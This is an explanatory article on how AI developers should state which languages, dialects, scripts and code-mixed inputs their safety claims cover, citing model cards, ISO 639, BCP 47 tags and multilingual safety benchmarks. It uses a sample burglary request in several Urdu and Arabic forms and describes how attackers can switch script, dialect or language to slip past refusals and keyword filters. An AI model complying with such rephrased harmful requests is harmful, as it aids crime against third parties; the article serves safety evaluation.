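# Stating which languages, dialects, scripts and mixed-language inputs an AI safety claim covers

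## What a statement of language coverage has to settle

The language coverage of an AI safety claim is the range of languages, dialects, scripts and mixtures of languages for which the claim is supposed to hold. Developers of chat assistants routinely make safety claims, for instance that an assistant will not help build a weapon, and base them on tests whose prompts are written in particular languages. A coverage statement is the part of the claim that states which language varieties the evidence covers, which others the developer infers from that evidence that the claim holds for, and which the claim excludes. "Language variety" here means any distinguishable form of a language, from a national standard to the way teenagers in one city text each other.

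### A claim, its evidence and its scope

Suppose a developer claims that "the assistant refuses harmful requests" and the evidence is a test in which it refused 990 of 1,000 harmful prompts, all in English. The developer needs to explain how this test supports a claim about harmful requests in general. Safety engineers call the document that does this a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in the particular setting where people will use it. A safety case has four components. The objective defines "safe enough", perhaps as complying with fewer than one harmful request in fifty. The evidence is the test run, the argument explains why the test run shows that the assistant meets the objective, and the scope is the range of conditions under which all of this holds.

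The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, long before today's chat assistants, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. The engineering definition they quote also ties safety to a setting, calling a system safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". On either definition, the claim "the assistant is safe" is incomplete unless it specifies a setting.

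Buhl and colleagues' examples of scope restrictions include a time limit, an assumption that a safeguard resists attack, and the exclusion of a use such as medical diagnosis. A limit on languages would be another restriction of this kind. Buhl and colleagues also want the developer to state which changes, such as expanding access, would call for an updated safety case. Launching the assistant in Pakistan looks like a change of that sort.

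Buhl and colleagues presume that a system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise, so under their rule a safety case that doesn't mention Urdu makes no claim about Urdu. Ordinary readers tend to assume that unmentioned languages are covered, since "refuses harmful requests" sounds as if it applies to whatever they type.

A statement of language coverage also needs an argument connecting its evidence to its claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published safety-case framework for frontier AI in which a claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. A developer can easily make the same mistake about language by putting "990 of 1,000 refused" underneath "refuses harmful requests" and leaving out the premise that the assistant will treat a request in Urdu as it treats the same request in English. Once the developer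 writes that premise down, a reviewer can ask what supports it.

### One request in three forms

Here is an English translation of a harmful request in Urdu, the national language of Pakistan, which many people in India also speak: "How do I break my neighbour's lock at night so that nobody finds out?"

- In Urdu's usual script, a form of the Arabic script: میں رات کو پڑوسی کا تالا کیسے توڑوں کہ کسی کو پتا نہ چلے؟
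- In Latin letters: *Main raat ko parosi ka tala kaise torun ke kisi ko pata na chale?*
- Mixed with English: *Main raat ko neighbour ka lock kaise break karun ke kisi ko pata na chale?*

The first two lines are the same sentence in different scripts, or writing systems. The second line is romanized text, which uses Latin letters for a language that people usually write in another script. Romanized Urdu has no fixed spelling, so *tala* may also appear as *taala*, and *torun* as *toroon*. The third line is an example of code-mixing, the use of two or more languages in one input, which some writers call code-switching. Its English words sit inside an Urdu sentence, and "break" takes an Urdu helping verb.

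All three lines count as Urdu and share the code *ur* in ISO 639, the international standard for language codes, but they are quite different inputs for a machine. The first and second have no letters in common, so a filter that looks for dangerous Urdu words in the Arabic-type script will find nothing in the second. In the third, the words that show the request is about burglary are English.

Language also varies by region or community (dialect) and by situation (register). A speaker from Hyderabad in southern India may use Deccani, which many people count as a form of Urdu, and say *nakko* for "don't", where a speaker from Lahore would use another word. Someone writing to an official might open with *barah-e-karam*, a formal "please", while a student messaging a friend would more likely start with *yaar*, roughly "mate". Each dialect and register can appear in either script, with or without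 English, so the number of combinations grows quickly.

It can be unclear which language a text is in. Everyday spoken Hindi and Urdu overlap heavily, and script is one of the clearest ways to tell them apart, but that clue is lost when either is written in Latin letters. Many readers would take the second line above for Hindi with slightly odd spelling, and a developer who lists Hindi but not Urdu could not easily say whether the claim covers that line.

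The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, treats these distinctions separately in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief on testing for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber misuse. The Forum asks evaluators to account for dialect, script and code-switching when they choose what to cover, and to report results by language, and by dialect or script where relevant, rather than as a single score.

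### Four things "supports Urdu" can mean

Developers mostly describe language coverage with the verb "support", which has at least four meanings. An assistant can satisfy one of them without satisfying the others.

The weakest claim is that the model can answer in the language. That ability comes largely from the text the developer used in training. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, a 2026 model card (the public description that accompanies a model), lists multilingual support in over 140 languages in its opening paragraph. Further down, the card lists 35 or more languages with out-of-the-box support, and 140 or more in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. Both figures can be right if "support" in the opening paragraph means roughly that the model was trained on text in the language, and in the later line that it works well without further tuning. Neither meaning concerns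 whether the model refuses harmful requests in that language.

A company that says it supports a language can also mean that it has decided to offer the product in that language. Meta's model card *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E* (April 2025) lists twelve supported languages, including Hindi but not Urdu, although pre-training covered 200. Meta puts use in any other language out of scope and makes developers who want to add one responsible for doing so safely. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* uses the phrase "officially supported languages" in the same sense, and lists eight for several earlier models and twelve for Llama 4. In its card for Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, Meta explicitly distinguished the languages the model can produce from those it offers, warning that the model might produce text in languages other than those that met Meta's thresholds for safety and helpfulness. NVIDIA hosts a copy of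 that card.

That warning concerns the third meaning, that somebody tested the system's safety in the language. For this meaning, the record has to name the language of the tests. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of multilingual models, describes a safety evaluation that focuses on English, Spanish and Catalan, the family's main languages. *Do-Not-Answer* (2023), a test set for the safeguards of language models, limits its evaluation to English, to single messages rather than longer conversations, and to prompts without worked examples. The safety section of the Gemma 4 card covers the kinds of harmful content tested and reports minimal policy violations, but names no language. Meta's Llama 4 card mentions multilingual benchmarks and multilingual specialists on the red team, the group that attacks a model to find its faults, but the passage on evaluations does not list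 their languages.

"We tested it in Urdu" leaves open how the prompts were written and what was tested. Evaluators may have translated English prompts or asked Urdu speakers to write new ones, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that translation can miss harms with no English equivalent. Evaluators may also have tested the model alone or with its safety filters. Google DeepMind ran its Gemma 4 safety tests without safety filters, while Meta tested Llama models together with Llama Guard 3, a separate model that screens inputs and outputs. If a product depends on a filter, the filter also has to handle romanized Urdu. The Forum recommends testing the model and the finished product separately, because otherwise nobody can tell which of them failed.

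The last meaning is that somebody infers safety in Urdu from tests in another language. Any broad claim involves some inference, because there are more than 7,000 spoken languages and, as the Forum concedes, no evaluation programme can cover them all in depth, but the inference still needs an argument. Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026) caution in their systematic review, *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, that safety mechanisms may not generalise well from English to other languages. An honest entry for an inferred language would therefore name the languages tested, as in "Urdu: inferred from English and Hindi", and explain why the results are expected to carry over, so that a reviewer can dispute the inference.

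The four meanings apply separately to each line of the burglary request. A developer might offer an assistant in Urdu, test it in the Arabic-type script, infer that the romanized form is safe, and never consider the mixed one.

### What goes wrong when the statement is vague

The more familiar error is to claim more than anyone tested, and honest developers can make it. Suppose the developer translates the thousand English prompts into Urdu in its usual script, finds that the assistant refuses nearly all of them, and truthfully publishes the statement "tested for safety in Urdu". A firm in Lahore then builds a pharmacy assistant on the model, repeats the statement to its customers, and serves a public that types mostly in Latin letters. The claim now covers a large group of people whose way of writing was never tested.

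Readers can also infer more than a developer claims. Someone who reads "over 140 languages" at the top of a model card and "minimal policy violations" near the bottom may well conclude that the model is safe in 140 languages. Google DeepMind does not claim that, but it also gives no list of test languages to prevent this misreading.

The opposite problem is that people cannot tell whether the claim covers them. A woman in Karachi who writes romanized Urdu with English nouns cannot tell from "supports Urdu" which of the four meanings applies, or whether the developer would count what she types as Urdu. Firms that build on the model face the same problem with more at stake, because they must decide what to test themselves. They may skip a test they needed if they wrongly assume the developer covered romanized text, or repeat one the developer has already run if they wrongly assume it did not.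 According to Buhl and colleagues, one use of a stated scope is that it can help governments and downstream developers avoid unsafe uses and deal with risks that the safety case leaves open.

A developer can precisely exclude Urdu from a safety claim, but a model that has learned Urdu will still answer in it. Buhl and colleagues note that a safety case may have to explain how the developer will prevent out-of-scope use. This is difficult for languages because the assistant would first have to recognise the excluded variety, and the second line of the burglary request shows why it might not.

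### Four views on how to say it

People who agree that a safety claim should state its language coverage can still disagree about how. One view is that a list of languages is enough, because standard names and codes are short, anyone can check them, and a buyer can use them to compare two developers quickly. On this view, naming the test languages would fix most vague claims, and finer detail can wait until someone shows that it matters.

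Another view is that a language name is too coarse, and that a developer should describe each variety by its language, script, region, register, and whether the text mixes languages. The three forms of the burglary request would then be three entries. This takes more work, because each entry needs its own evidence or an argument that evidence from a similar variety applies.

A third group of ideas comes from automated driving, where engineers specify a vehicle's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is designed to work safely. For language, developers would specify the inputs the assistant is built to handle, compare them with what people actually send, and decide in advance how the assistant should behave when an input falls outside the specification. A list of languages or attributes would then be one part of that specification.

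The remaining view, the most sceptical, concerns deliberate misuse. A burglar who gets a refusal in one form of Urdu can try another form, or another language, even one the developer never meant to offer. The Frontier Model Forum similarly asks for broader language coverage in adversarial testing than in ordinary testing, because attackers can exploit any language, even one with few ordinary users. If that is right, a list of languages can show what the developer tested but not the full extent of the danger.

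Much of the disagreement depends on a factual question about how well safe behaviour in one variety predicts safe behaviour in another. If an assistant that refuses the burglar's request in the Arabic-type script nearly always refuses it in Latin letters too, "Urdu" is an adequate entry and the extra attributes add little. If it often complies in Latin letters, "Urdu" alone leaves out what a reader most needs to know. The same question arises between dialects, between formal and casual writing, and between whole languages, and the answers need not match.

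It also matters who chooses the input. A claim about ordinary users can rely on what they usually write, which a developer can measure, but a claim about attackers can't, since an attacker will look for untested forms. A developer with a fixed budget can test a few varieties thoroughly or many lightly. Buhl and colleagues point out that developers have a commercial interest in a wide scope, which is some reason to want the statement to identify the varieties that were tested only lightly.

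## The case for a list of languages

The simplest coverage statement lists only the languages tested, preferably with their standard codes. For an assistant tested only in English, it would read "Safety tests: English (en)". Supporters of this approach can accept that romanized Urdu is a different input from Urdu in its usual script. They argue that many safety claims lack even this short list, which is very useful to readers and takes a developer a minute to write.

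### How often people leave the language out

Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, counted how often researchers fail to name the languages they study. They gathered papers from 2020 to 2024 at the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main scholarly society for computer processing of language, and kept those with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract. Of the nearly 300 papers that remained, 28% were unrelated to the safety of language models. For each of the others, they recorded by hand the topic, the languages, and whether the paper named those languages. If a paper named none, they worked out the language from its datasets.

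In 50.6% of the papers that studied only English, the authors never mentioned English. Authors who studied one other language, or several languages, always named them.

"About half" is a fair reading of the figure, which is not precise to the decimal place. Yong and colleagues labelled the papers themselves. When pairs of them labelled the same papers, their agreement on whether the languages were specified averaged 0.80 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance and reaches 1 when two people always agree. Their keyword search will also have missed papers on topics such as toxic language that use neither "safe" nor "safety".

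Leaving out the language can mislead readers outside the field. Every paper in this sample that named no language was about English, and an insider would assume so. The pharmacy firm in Lahore lacks that background, as does a regulator who reads "our method reduces harmful responses" as a finding about language models in general. The norm of naming the language is known as Bender's rule, after the linguist Emily Bender. Yong and colleagues give another reason to follow it: safety training does not always carry over between languages, so later researchers need to know in which languages a result has been checked.

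Product developers are somewhat better than researchers at mentioning languages, but mostly when they describe what the product can do. Yong and colleagues also looked at the top models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote on answers. Of the 24 models with a technical report, 20 had wide multilingual support, but the developers of only 5 reported safety training and adversarial testing in several languages. That count is old, from May 2025, but Bhatia and Vashistha made a similar complaint in February 2026 in *Can the bot really ‘speak your language’?*, an opinion piece that gives no count. They wrote that some of the biggest developers claim 20 or even over 100 languages but test many of their models only on general knowledge, for example with a multiple-choice exam on science and law.

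Authors who submit papers to these conferences already fill in a field for the languages studied, but the field is private, and Yong and colleagues propose making it public. Developers also know which languages they tested. Much of the appeal of a list is that people only have to publish what they already know, whereas a finer description may require them to find out more.

### Comparing two systems

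A list also helps readers avoid bad comparisons. Yong and colleagues reprint harmlessness scores that Wang and colleagues published in 2024 for several older chat models. Higher scores are safer. The models include Llama-2, from Meta, and Vicuna, which university researchers built on an earlier Llama. Each language appears with its two-letter code.

| Language | Llama-2 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| English (en) | 85.4 | 94.0 |
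| Chinese (zh) | 73.5 | 89.4 |
| French (fr) | 83.2 | 90.6 |
| Russian (ru) | 82.3 | 83.3 |
| German (de) | 82.0 | 88.3 |
| Arabic (ar) | no score | 43.4 |
| Hindi (hi) | 63.5 | 36.8 |
| Spanish (es) | 79.3 | 88.8 |
| Japanese (ja) | 71.0 | 60.2 |
| Bengali (bn) | no score | 18.4 |
| Average | 77.5 | 69.3 |

Llama-2 has a clearly safer average score than Vicuna, 77.5 against 69.3, but the averages cover different languages. Vicuna's covers ten, while Llama-2's covers eight because it has no score for Arabic or Bengali, two of Vicuna's three worst languages. Over the eight languages they share, Vicuna averages 78.9, slightly ahead of Llama-2. A buyer would need to see the list of languages behind each average to notice the problem, and the separate scores to recalculate the averages.

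Yong and colleagues use the same data to argue against reporting only an average. Among the four models they show, OpenAI's ChatGPT of 2022 has the highest average, 85.6, but scores only 62.6 in Bengali, while Google's PaLM-2 averages 82.2 and scores at least 70.1 in every language. They recommend reporting the worst language next to the average. The Frontier Model Forum also asks for results by language. The list is therefore most useful when it gives a score for each entry, which makes it longer but still short enough to fit on a page.

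### How the codes work

Language names are somewhat inconsistent. Persian and Farsi usually refer to the same language, and one developer may list Serbo-Croatian where another lists Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian. ISO 639 addresses this by giving each language a short code. An outside body controls what each code means, so a developer cannot quietly broaden it.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) approved the first version of its language codes in 1967, using one or two letters for each language (English was E or En). It switched to two-letter codes in 1988 and later added longer codes in separate parts, as libraries and then software companies wanted more languages. In 2023 ISO merged the surviving parts into one standard, ISO 639:2023, and renamed them "sets". A language coding agency, formerly called a registration authority, maintains each set, and a joint maintenance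 agency in Norway supervises them all.

| Set | Form of code | What it covers | Coding agency | Entries, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two letters (*ur*) | Widely used languages | Infoterm | 183 |
| 2 | Three letters (*urd*) | Languages and groups, chiefly for libraries | Library of Congress | 482 |
| 3 | Three letters (*urd*) | Individual languages, as completely as possible | SIL International | 7,916 |
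| 5 | Three letters (*inc*, the Indic languages) | Families and groups | Library of Congress | 115 |

These counts leave out a few special codes and a block that anyone may use privately. A code never means different things in different sets, which matters for auditing. A language can have more than one code, however. Chinese is *zh* in Set 1, and in Set 2 it is both *chi*, from its English name, and *zho*, from its Chinese name. A computer can convert between these codes instantly, so a buyer can compare lists from developers who choose different sets.

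People also seem to agree on what goes in such a list. When Yong and colleagues had pairs of annotators record the languages each paper covered, the average overlap was 0.96 (the number of languages on both lists divided by the number on either). This was a fairly easy test, since most of the papers covered only English. Still, two readers seem unlikely to agree so closely on whether a paper's prompts were formal or casual.

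### What "Arabic: tested" leaves open

Some codes cover much more than others because Set 3 includes macrolanguages, entries that group several individually coded languages. The category exists mostly for bookkeeping. Sets 1 and 2 had one entry for Arabic, which Set 3 divided, and the macrolanguage *ara* connects the old entry to the new ones. It contains 28 languages, including Standard Arabic (*arb*), Egyptian (*arz*), Moroccan (*ary*), Levantine (*apc*) and Gulf Arabic (*afb*).

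Here is part of the burglar's request, "How do I break the lock?", in three of these:

- Standard Arabic: كيف أكسر القفل؟ *Kayfa aksiru l-qufl?*
- Egyptian: أكسر القفل إزاي؟ *Aksar el-ifl izzay?*
- Moroccan: كيفاش نهرس القفل؟ *Kifash nherres l-qfel?*

The Egyptian sentence has the same written verb and noun as the standard one, but it uses a different question word and puts it at the end instead of the beginning. The Moroccan sentence has a different verb, with the prefix *n-*, which means "I" in Moroccan Arabic but "we" in Standard Arabic. A filter that looks for the standard phrase "break the lock" would catch the standard and Egyptian sentences but miss the Moroccan one.

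Suppose a developer writes "Arabic: tested". Modern Standard Arabic (*arb*) is the language of newspapers, schoolbooks and official letters, and translators normally produce it when a client asks for Arabic. If the developer had a thousand English prompts translated, the tests were very probably in *arb*. But hardly anyone chats with friends in *arb*, and a reader in Casablanca could reasonably take "Arabic" to include the way she writes. The entry is accurate only if it means that the developer tested a form of Arabic, not Arabic as people use it, and she cannot tell from the entry which was meant.

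A list can avoid this problem by using the narrower code. Replacing *ar* (Arabic) with *arb* (Standard Arabic) adds only one letter and makes clear which variety the developer tested. The developer can then add a line such as "other members of *ara*: inferred", and a reviewer can ask why the inference should hold.

The macrolanguage code for Chinese, *zh* or *zho*, formally covers 19 languages, including Mandarin (*cmn*) and Cantonese (*yue*), but people usually use *zh* to mean Mandarin and seldom use *cmn*. Most Cantonese speakers can write standard Chinese, which follows Mandarin, so a Mandarin test may be quite informative for them. But many also write the way they talk, using 唔知 instead of 不知道 for "don't know".

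The standard also groups languages inconsistently. Hindi and Urdu have separate codes and no shared macrolanguage, as do German and Bavarian, although Hindi and Urdu speakers can largely understand each other. Chinese is a macrolanguage, even though many of its members are mutually unintelligible. A developer therefore can't assume that test results for one language in a group apply to the others, or that they don't apply to languages outside it.

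### What developers and test makers declare

Anthropic comes close to what the list view asks for. In Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), two versions of one model with different safeguards, the section on harmful requests names its test languages in full: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The prompts span 16 policy areas, and the score is the share of prompts to which the model's response did not facilitate the harm. Anthropic put harmless prompts on sensitive subjects in the same seven languages to catch needless refusals, so a model could not do well by turning down everything in Hindi. (The models already have successors, which Anthropic announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* in November 2026.)

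Of the seven names, "Mandarin Chinese" identifies one language within its ISO macrolanguage, while "Arabic" could mean any of 28. Adding one word would make "Arabic" equally precise.

The main table also pools the scores, giving one figure per model for all seven languages. Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% harmless through the programming interface with no added instructions, and 99.53% in Anthropic's own app, which gives the model a standing set of instructions. If each language supplied a seventh of the prompts and every failure fell in one language, the harmless rate there would be about 63% in the first setting and 97% in the second. That is unlikely, but the pooled figure can't rule it out. A higher pooled score does put a tighter limit on how low the rate in any one language could be.

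The list covers only those particular tests. Anthropic names no language in its descriptions of the multi-turn tests, in which a simulated user tries to steer the model over a long conversation, or the test of malicious coding requests. Those tests may well have been in English only. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it expects the results to hold in languages outside the seven it lists, such as Urdu, or excludes those languages from the claim. Meta's Llama 4 card does rule out unlisted languages, but neither it nor Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 card names the test languages where it describes the evaluations.

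A list of languages also needs to state what the tests measured. *Introducing IndQA* (OpenAI, 2025) announces a test that covers 12 languages, but it measures cultural understanding and reasoning about India. Listing those 12 under "languages tested" would be accurate but would mislead anyone who wanted to know what the model refuses.

Independent tests fit the list format even better, because their makers build them one language at a time. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes benchmarks, runs AILuminate, a set of safety tests for chat assistants across twelve categories of hazard. Each language edition has over 24,000 prompts. MLCommons publishes half of them for practice and keeps the other half private for the official test. A developer who writes "French: AILuminate" is therefore citing a test with roughly 12,000 prompts that the developer has not seen and an outside party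 controls.

AILuminate also shows how quickly such a list goes out of date. In February 2025, insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025) reported the addition of French and said Chinese and Hindi would follow later that year. By May, according to MLCommons (2025), it had a proof of concept in Chinese and a partnership with NASSCOM, the Indian technology trade association, to develop Hindi. In June 2026, the AILuminate page listed Chinese among the available safety tests but also, further down, as "in development" along with Hindi. Public results existed only in English and French. MLCommons' *Expanding AILuminate* page describes the existing Chinese test as "limited".

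A buyer who wants to know whether AILuminate covers Chinese can therefore find three different answers from MLCommons. Because the languages are listed, readers can easily spot the conflict and write to ask about it. In prose about "global relevance", the same contradiction might go unnoticed for years. The page also has a different list for each test. AILuminate's test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) exists only in English, with Chinese and Hindi attacks in development.

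Governments have begun to ask for testing in more than one language, but the public commitments do not appear to call for a particular format. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) describe the voluntary commitments from the 2026 AI summit in New Delhi, which include evaluating models in multiple languages. They worry that this will become a box-ticking exercise. A published list would at least let outsiders see which languages developers had tested.

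### How much one entry can hold

A bare list of languages doesn't show how much each one was studied. Yong and colleagues found that researchers tend to study languages other than English in large batches, with little attention to any one of them. Afrikaans appears in their sample in a single paper that covers about 30 languages, yet a bare list would present it the same way as English, which most of the field studies. A developer who wants to look thorough also has a reason to add languages in which it ran only fifty prompts. Giving the number of prompts beside each language largely solves this and adds only a column.

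A list of languages should also mark which entries use translated prompts, because codes such as *hi* and *en* don't show this. For new editions in Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese, among others, MLCommons is writing locally relevant prompts and having native speakers check them. It is also adapting the hazard categories to each region, because what counts as harmful varies. This should make each edition a better test of its own language, but a 95% in Hindi and a 95% in English will come from different questions, graded against somewhat different definitions of harm. Results from translated prompts would be easier to compare, but the prompts could miss what matters locally.

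Bhatia and colleagues think that language is often the wrong unit for testing. They argue that an assistant that gives information on reproductive health in Tagalog is better tested with questions about reproductive health that account for the barriers people face in the Philippines than with general tests in Tagalog. That seems right for a product with one known purpose. It is a weaker objection to listing languages when a model will end up in thousands of products, because the developer cannot know the settings, and the languages are among the few things it can state in advance. If the developer lists Tagalog as untested, the firm building the health assistant knows that it needs to test it.

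ISO 639 once had a part that covered varieties below the level of a language. Part 6, from 2009, gave four-letter codes to more than 21,000 varieties, including dialects, and ISO withdrew it in 2014. The withdrawal doesn't prove that a finer catalogue is unworkable, but developers can no longer find official codes in ISO 639 for varieties that Set 3 does not separate. Defenders of the list can fairly ask anyone who wants more detail to show, variety by variety, that it changes the safety result, since every additional entry needs tests that somebody has to pay for.

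But ISO 639 codes don't distinguish scripts or specify which languages are mixed. All three forms of the burglary request are *ur*. Language tags, an internet standard that builds on ISO 639, can add the script, which would separate the first form from the second. The third form mixes Urdu and English, and ISO 639 has the code *mul* for content in multiple languages. But a reader seeing *mul* on a list could not tell whether the developer had tested Urdu with English or Welsh with Portuguese.

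## The case for describing each variety by its attributes

Supporters of a finer description want readers to be able to tell whether a claim covers the way they write. They would split the single entry *ur* by recording script, region, register and any mixing of languages as separate attributes. The woman in Karachi could then match her messages to an entry that reads "Urdu, Latin letters, casual, with some English words".

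Attributes are also easy to record at the start and hard to recover later. Whoever commissions test prompts knows who wrote them, where the writers live and whether they worked from an English original. If a researcher later finds that assistants are less safe in casual Urdu, a developer who noted the register can split its old results by register, while one who recorded only an overall 95% for Urdu would have to run new tests or guess the register from the prompts.

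There is some evidence that the attributes affect safety results. Mustafa and Wu (2026) describe IndoSafety, a safety test for Indonesian, in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (*Journal of Online Trust and Safety*), a review of 37 benchmarks. Models that appeared safe on formal Indonesian prompts gave unsafe answers substantially more often to prompts in colloquial Indonesian or in regional languages such as Javanese. A list of language codes would distinguish Javanese from Indonesian, but formal and colloquial Indonesian share the code *id*.

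### The parts of a language tag

Developers already have a notation for some of these attributes. Web pages and other software use language tags, which combine codes for language, script and region in one label. *Language Tags* (Phillips and Davis, 2009), the main part of the internet standard BCP 47, gives the current rules. A tag is a sequence of short subtags separated by hyphens, and each subtag narrows what the tag identifies.

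| Piece | Form | Where the values come from | Urdu example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Usually two or three letters | ISO 639 | *ur* |
| Script | Four letters | ISO 15924, the standard for script codes | *Arab*, *Latn* |
| Region | Two letters or three digits | ISO country codes or United Nations area codes | *PK*, *IN* |
| Variant | Usually five to eight characters | Individual registration | none here |
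| Extension | One character, then further pieces | A separate specification for each extension | *t-en* |
| Private use | *x*, then further pieces | Agreement among the people who use it | *x-casual* |

Only the language is required in an ordinary tag. The parts come in a fixed order, so a program can identify each one by its length and position, even if it has not processed that code before. Capitalisation is a convention and does not affect the tag's meaning.

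The burglary request in Urdu's usual script gets the tag *ur-Arab-PK*, which stands for Urdu in the Arabic script as people use it in Pakistan. The romanized version gets *ur-Latn-PK*.

Phillips and Davis recommend omitting the script from a language tag when it adds nothing, or when the official registry lists a default script for the language. This keeps tags short on web pages but can make a safety claim ambiguous. In a coverage statement, a bare *ur* could mean that the developer tested Urdu in its usual script and followed the rule, or that nobody recorded the script. The standard only recommends this omission, so a careful developer can still write *ur-Arab*.

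The region part of a tag is rather coarse. *ur-IN* means Urdu as used in India, so it puts Deccani speakers in Hyderabad under the same tag as people in Lucknow. A developer can be more specific than a country only if the dialect has its own language code or a registered variant. Valencian, a form of Catalan, has a registered variant and can be written *ca-valencia*, but many local varieties have neither a code nor a variant.

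The "T" extension is the least familiar piece and possibly the most useful for safety testing. Davis, Phillips and colleagues (2012), in *BCP 47 Extension T*, designed it for "transformed" content, meaning text that someone has translated, transcribed or transliterated (converted letter by letter into another script). After the letter *t* comes a tag for the source. Applied to Urdu, the pattern gives:

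- *ur-Arab-t-en*: Urdu in the Arabic script, transformed from English, as when a translator starts from English prompts.
- *ur-Latn-t-ur-arab*: Urdu in Latin letters, transformed from Urdu in the Arabic script.
- *ur-Latn-t-ur-arab-m0-alaloc*: the same, following the published convention of the American Library Association and the Library of Congress. The piece *m0* introduces the method.

A plain list of codes such as *ur* and *hi* doesn't show whether the prompts are translations. More detailed tags can show this, and they can also separate romanized text that a program produced from romanized text that people typed. If evaluators use software to convert a thousand Urdu prompts into Latin letters, it will spell "lock" the same way every time, perhaps as *tālā* if it follows the library convention. Most people in Lahore will type *tala* or *taala* instead. The tag *ur-Latn-t-ur-arab* shows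 that the test used converted text, whereas *ur-Latn* could describe either kind.

One weakness of the extension is its broad definition. Besides translation and transliteration, it covers text "in some other way influenced by the source", and Davis and colleagues give the example of a speech recognizer for English with a Chinese accent. Within weeks, in *New extension for transformed languages* (2012), a message to the mailing list on language tags, Michael Everson called that description "extremely vague" and regretted the loss of precision. For the burglary request, *ur-Latn-t-en* could mean either a romanized Urdu translation of an English prompt or the third form, in which an Urdu speaker uses the English words "lock" and "break". A developer who relies on the tag should add a sentence saying which is meant.

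### What a tag leaves out

Language tags don't record informal spelling. Davis and colleagues illustrate how much romanized Arabic varies with the name of the former Libyan leader. They give four ways to write the first consonant, six for the middle one and two for the last letter, which makes 48 spellings, from Gadafi to Khazzafy. Their method field can name a published convention, but someone texting a friend doesn't follow one. The romanized burglary request has fourteen words. If ten of them have two common spellings each, people can write the sentence in 1,024 ways, all of them tagged *ur-Latn*.

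The standard also has no component for register. An Urdu request gets the same tag whether it opens with the formal *barah-e-karam* or the casual *yaar*, and formal and colloquial Indonesian share a tag.

A tag also doesn't give the proportions of a mixture. Even if a reader understands *ur-Latn-t-en* as Urdu mixed with English, the tag fits both an Urdu paragraph with one English noun and a message in which every noun is English and only the grammar is Urdu. Reporting the proportions requires a number, and researchers have several competing ways to calculate one.

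A developer can fill these gaps with the private piece, writing *ur-Latn-PK-x-casual* and defining "casual" in the coverage statement. But under the rules, that piece means only what its users agree it means. Another developer might use *x-casual* for text with emojis, and a buyer comparing the two tags could not tell that they meant different things. A tag can therefore abbreviate a written definition of register but cannot replace it.

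### Eight ways in which a language varies

ISO 21636, a three-part series titled *Language coding*, provides a fuller list of attributes. Part 2 (2023) describes eight dimensions along which a single language varies. Part 1 (2024) defines the terms, and Part 3 (2024) explains how to apply them. ISO wrote the series for archives, libraries and makers of language technology and does not discuss AI safety in it, so the last column below is an application of the framework.

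| Dimension | What it distinguishes | What it could add to a safety claim |
|---|---|---|
| Space | Dialects and standard varieties | Whether the tests include Deccani or only the Urdu of schoolbooks |
| Time | Historical periods of a language | How old the test prompts are |
| Social group | The language of social groups and of specialised fields | Whether the tests use street names for drugs as well as pharmacists' names |
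| Medium | Spoken, written, signed and combined forms | Whether written tests stand behind a claim about a voice assistant |
| Situation | Registers, from formal to casual | Whether the prompts read like letters or like text messages |
| Individual speaker | One person's own way of using the language | How many different people wrote the prompts |
| Proficiency | Native speakers and learners | Whether the tests include learners' mistakes |
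| Communicative functioning | Typical, enhanced or impaired communication | Whether the tests include people with a language disorder |

Situation and space probably matter most for a chat assistant, because every user writes in some register and many write in a dialect. Medium matters a lot if people can talk to the assistant, since a speech recognizer may transcribe a dialect word as a different word before the model receives it. It matters much less for a product that accepts only typed text, where one line in the statement can give the medium for every entry.

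Proficiency deserves more attention than it usually gets. Many people use English as a second or third language, and a developer who reports English as tested after using only fluent writers' prompts has not shown how the assistant treats theirs. Whether to specify social group depends on the product. The pharmacy assistant in Lahore needs tests with customers' words for medicines, while a travel assistant might not need that entry. Impaired communicative functioning affects fewer users, but a failure there may be serious if the assistant serves patients, such as people who have had a stroke.

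The two attributes that matter least are time and the individual speaker. Users write in today's language, so the date of the tests gives readers most of what they need, although slang can go out of date within a few years. ISO notes that metadata often identify the speaker already, so people will usually not need to code this dimension. A profile of each writer is not worth including in a safety claim, but the number of writers is, because a thousand prompts from one person share that person's habits.

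The eight dimensions do not cover everything in the burglary request. They describe variation within one language, so none of them covers mixing two. The closest ISO example is a diaspora variety, "Urdu spoken in London (with influence from English)". That label would suit a Londoner who writes the third form, but it describes where she lives better than it describes her sentence. Part 3 relies on existing codes for scripts. A developer therefore needs the eight dimensions, the script and a description of any mixture, though most entries will use only four or five of these.

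ISO also assigns no codes for the dimensions. It calls BCP 47 "far from complete" and suggests that someone could extend it, perhaps with one extension per dimension. ISO itself offers labels only as examples, along with a few very general values, and plans a way to register values for a future edition. Until then, two developers who follow the same standard can write "casual" and "colloquial" for the same thing, and a computer will not match them the way it matches *ur* with *urd*.

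### From datasets to safety tests

Researchers in language technology were asking for descriptions of this kind before chat assistants became common. In 2018 Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements, written descriptions that accompany a language dataset so that later users can judge what the data represent. A safety test is also a dataset, so a claim based on it can cover only the language in it.

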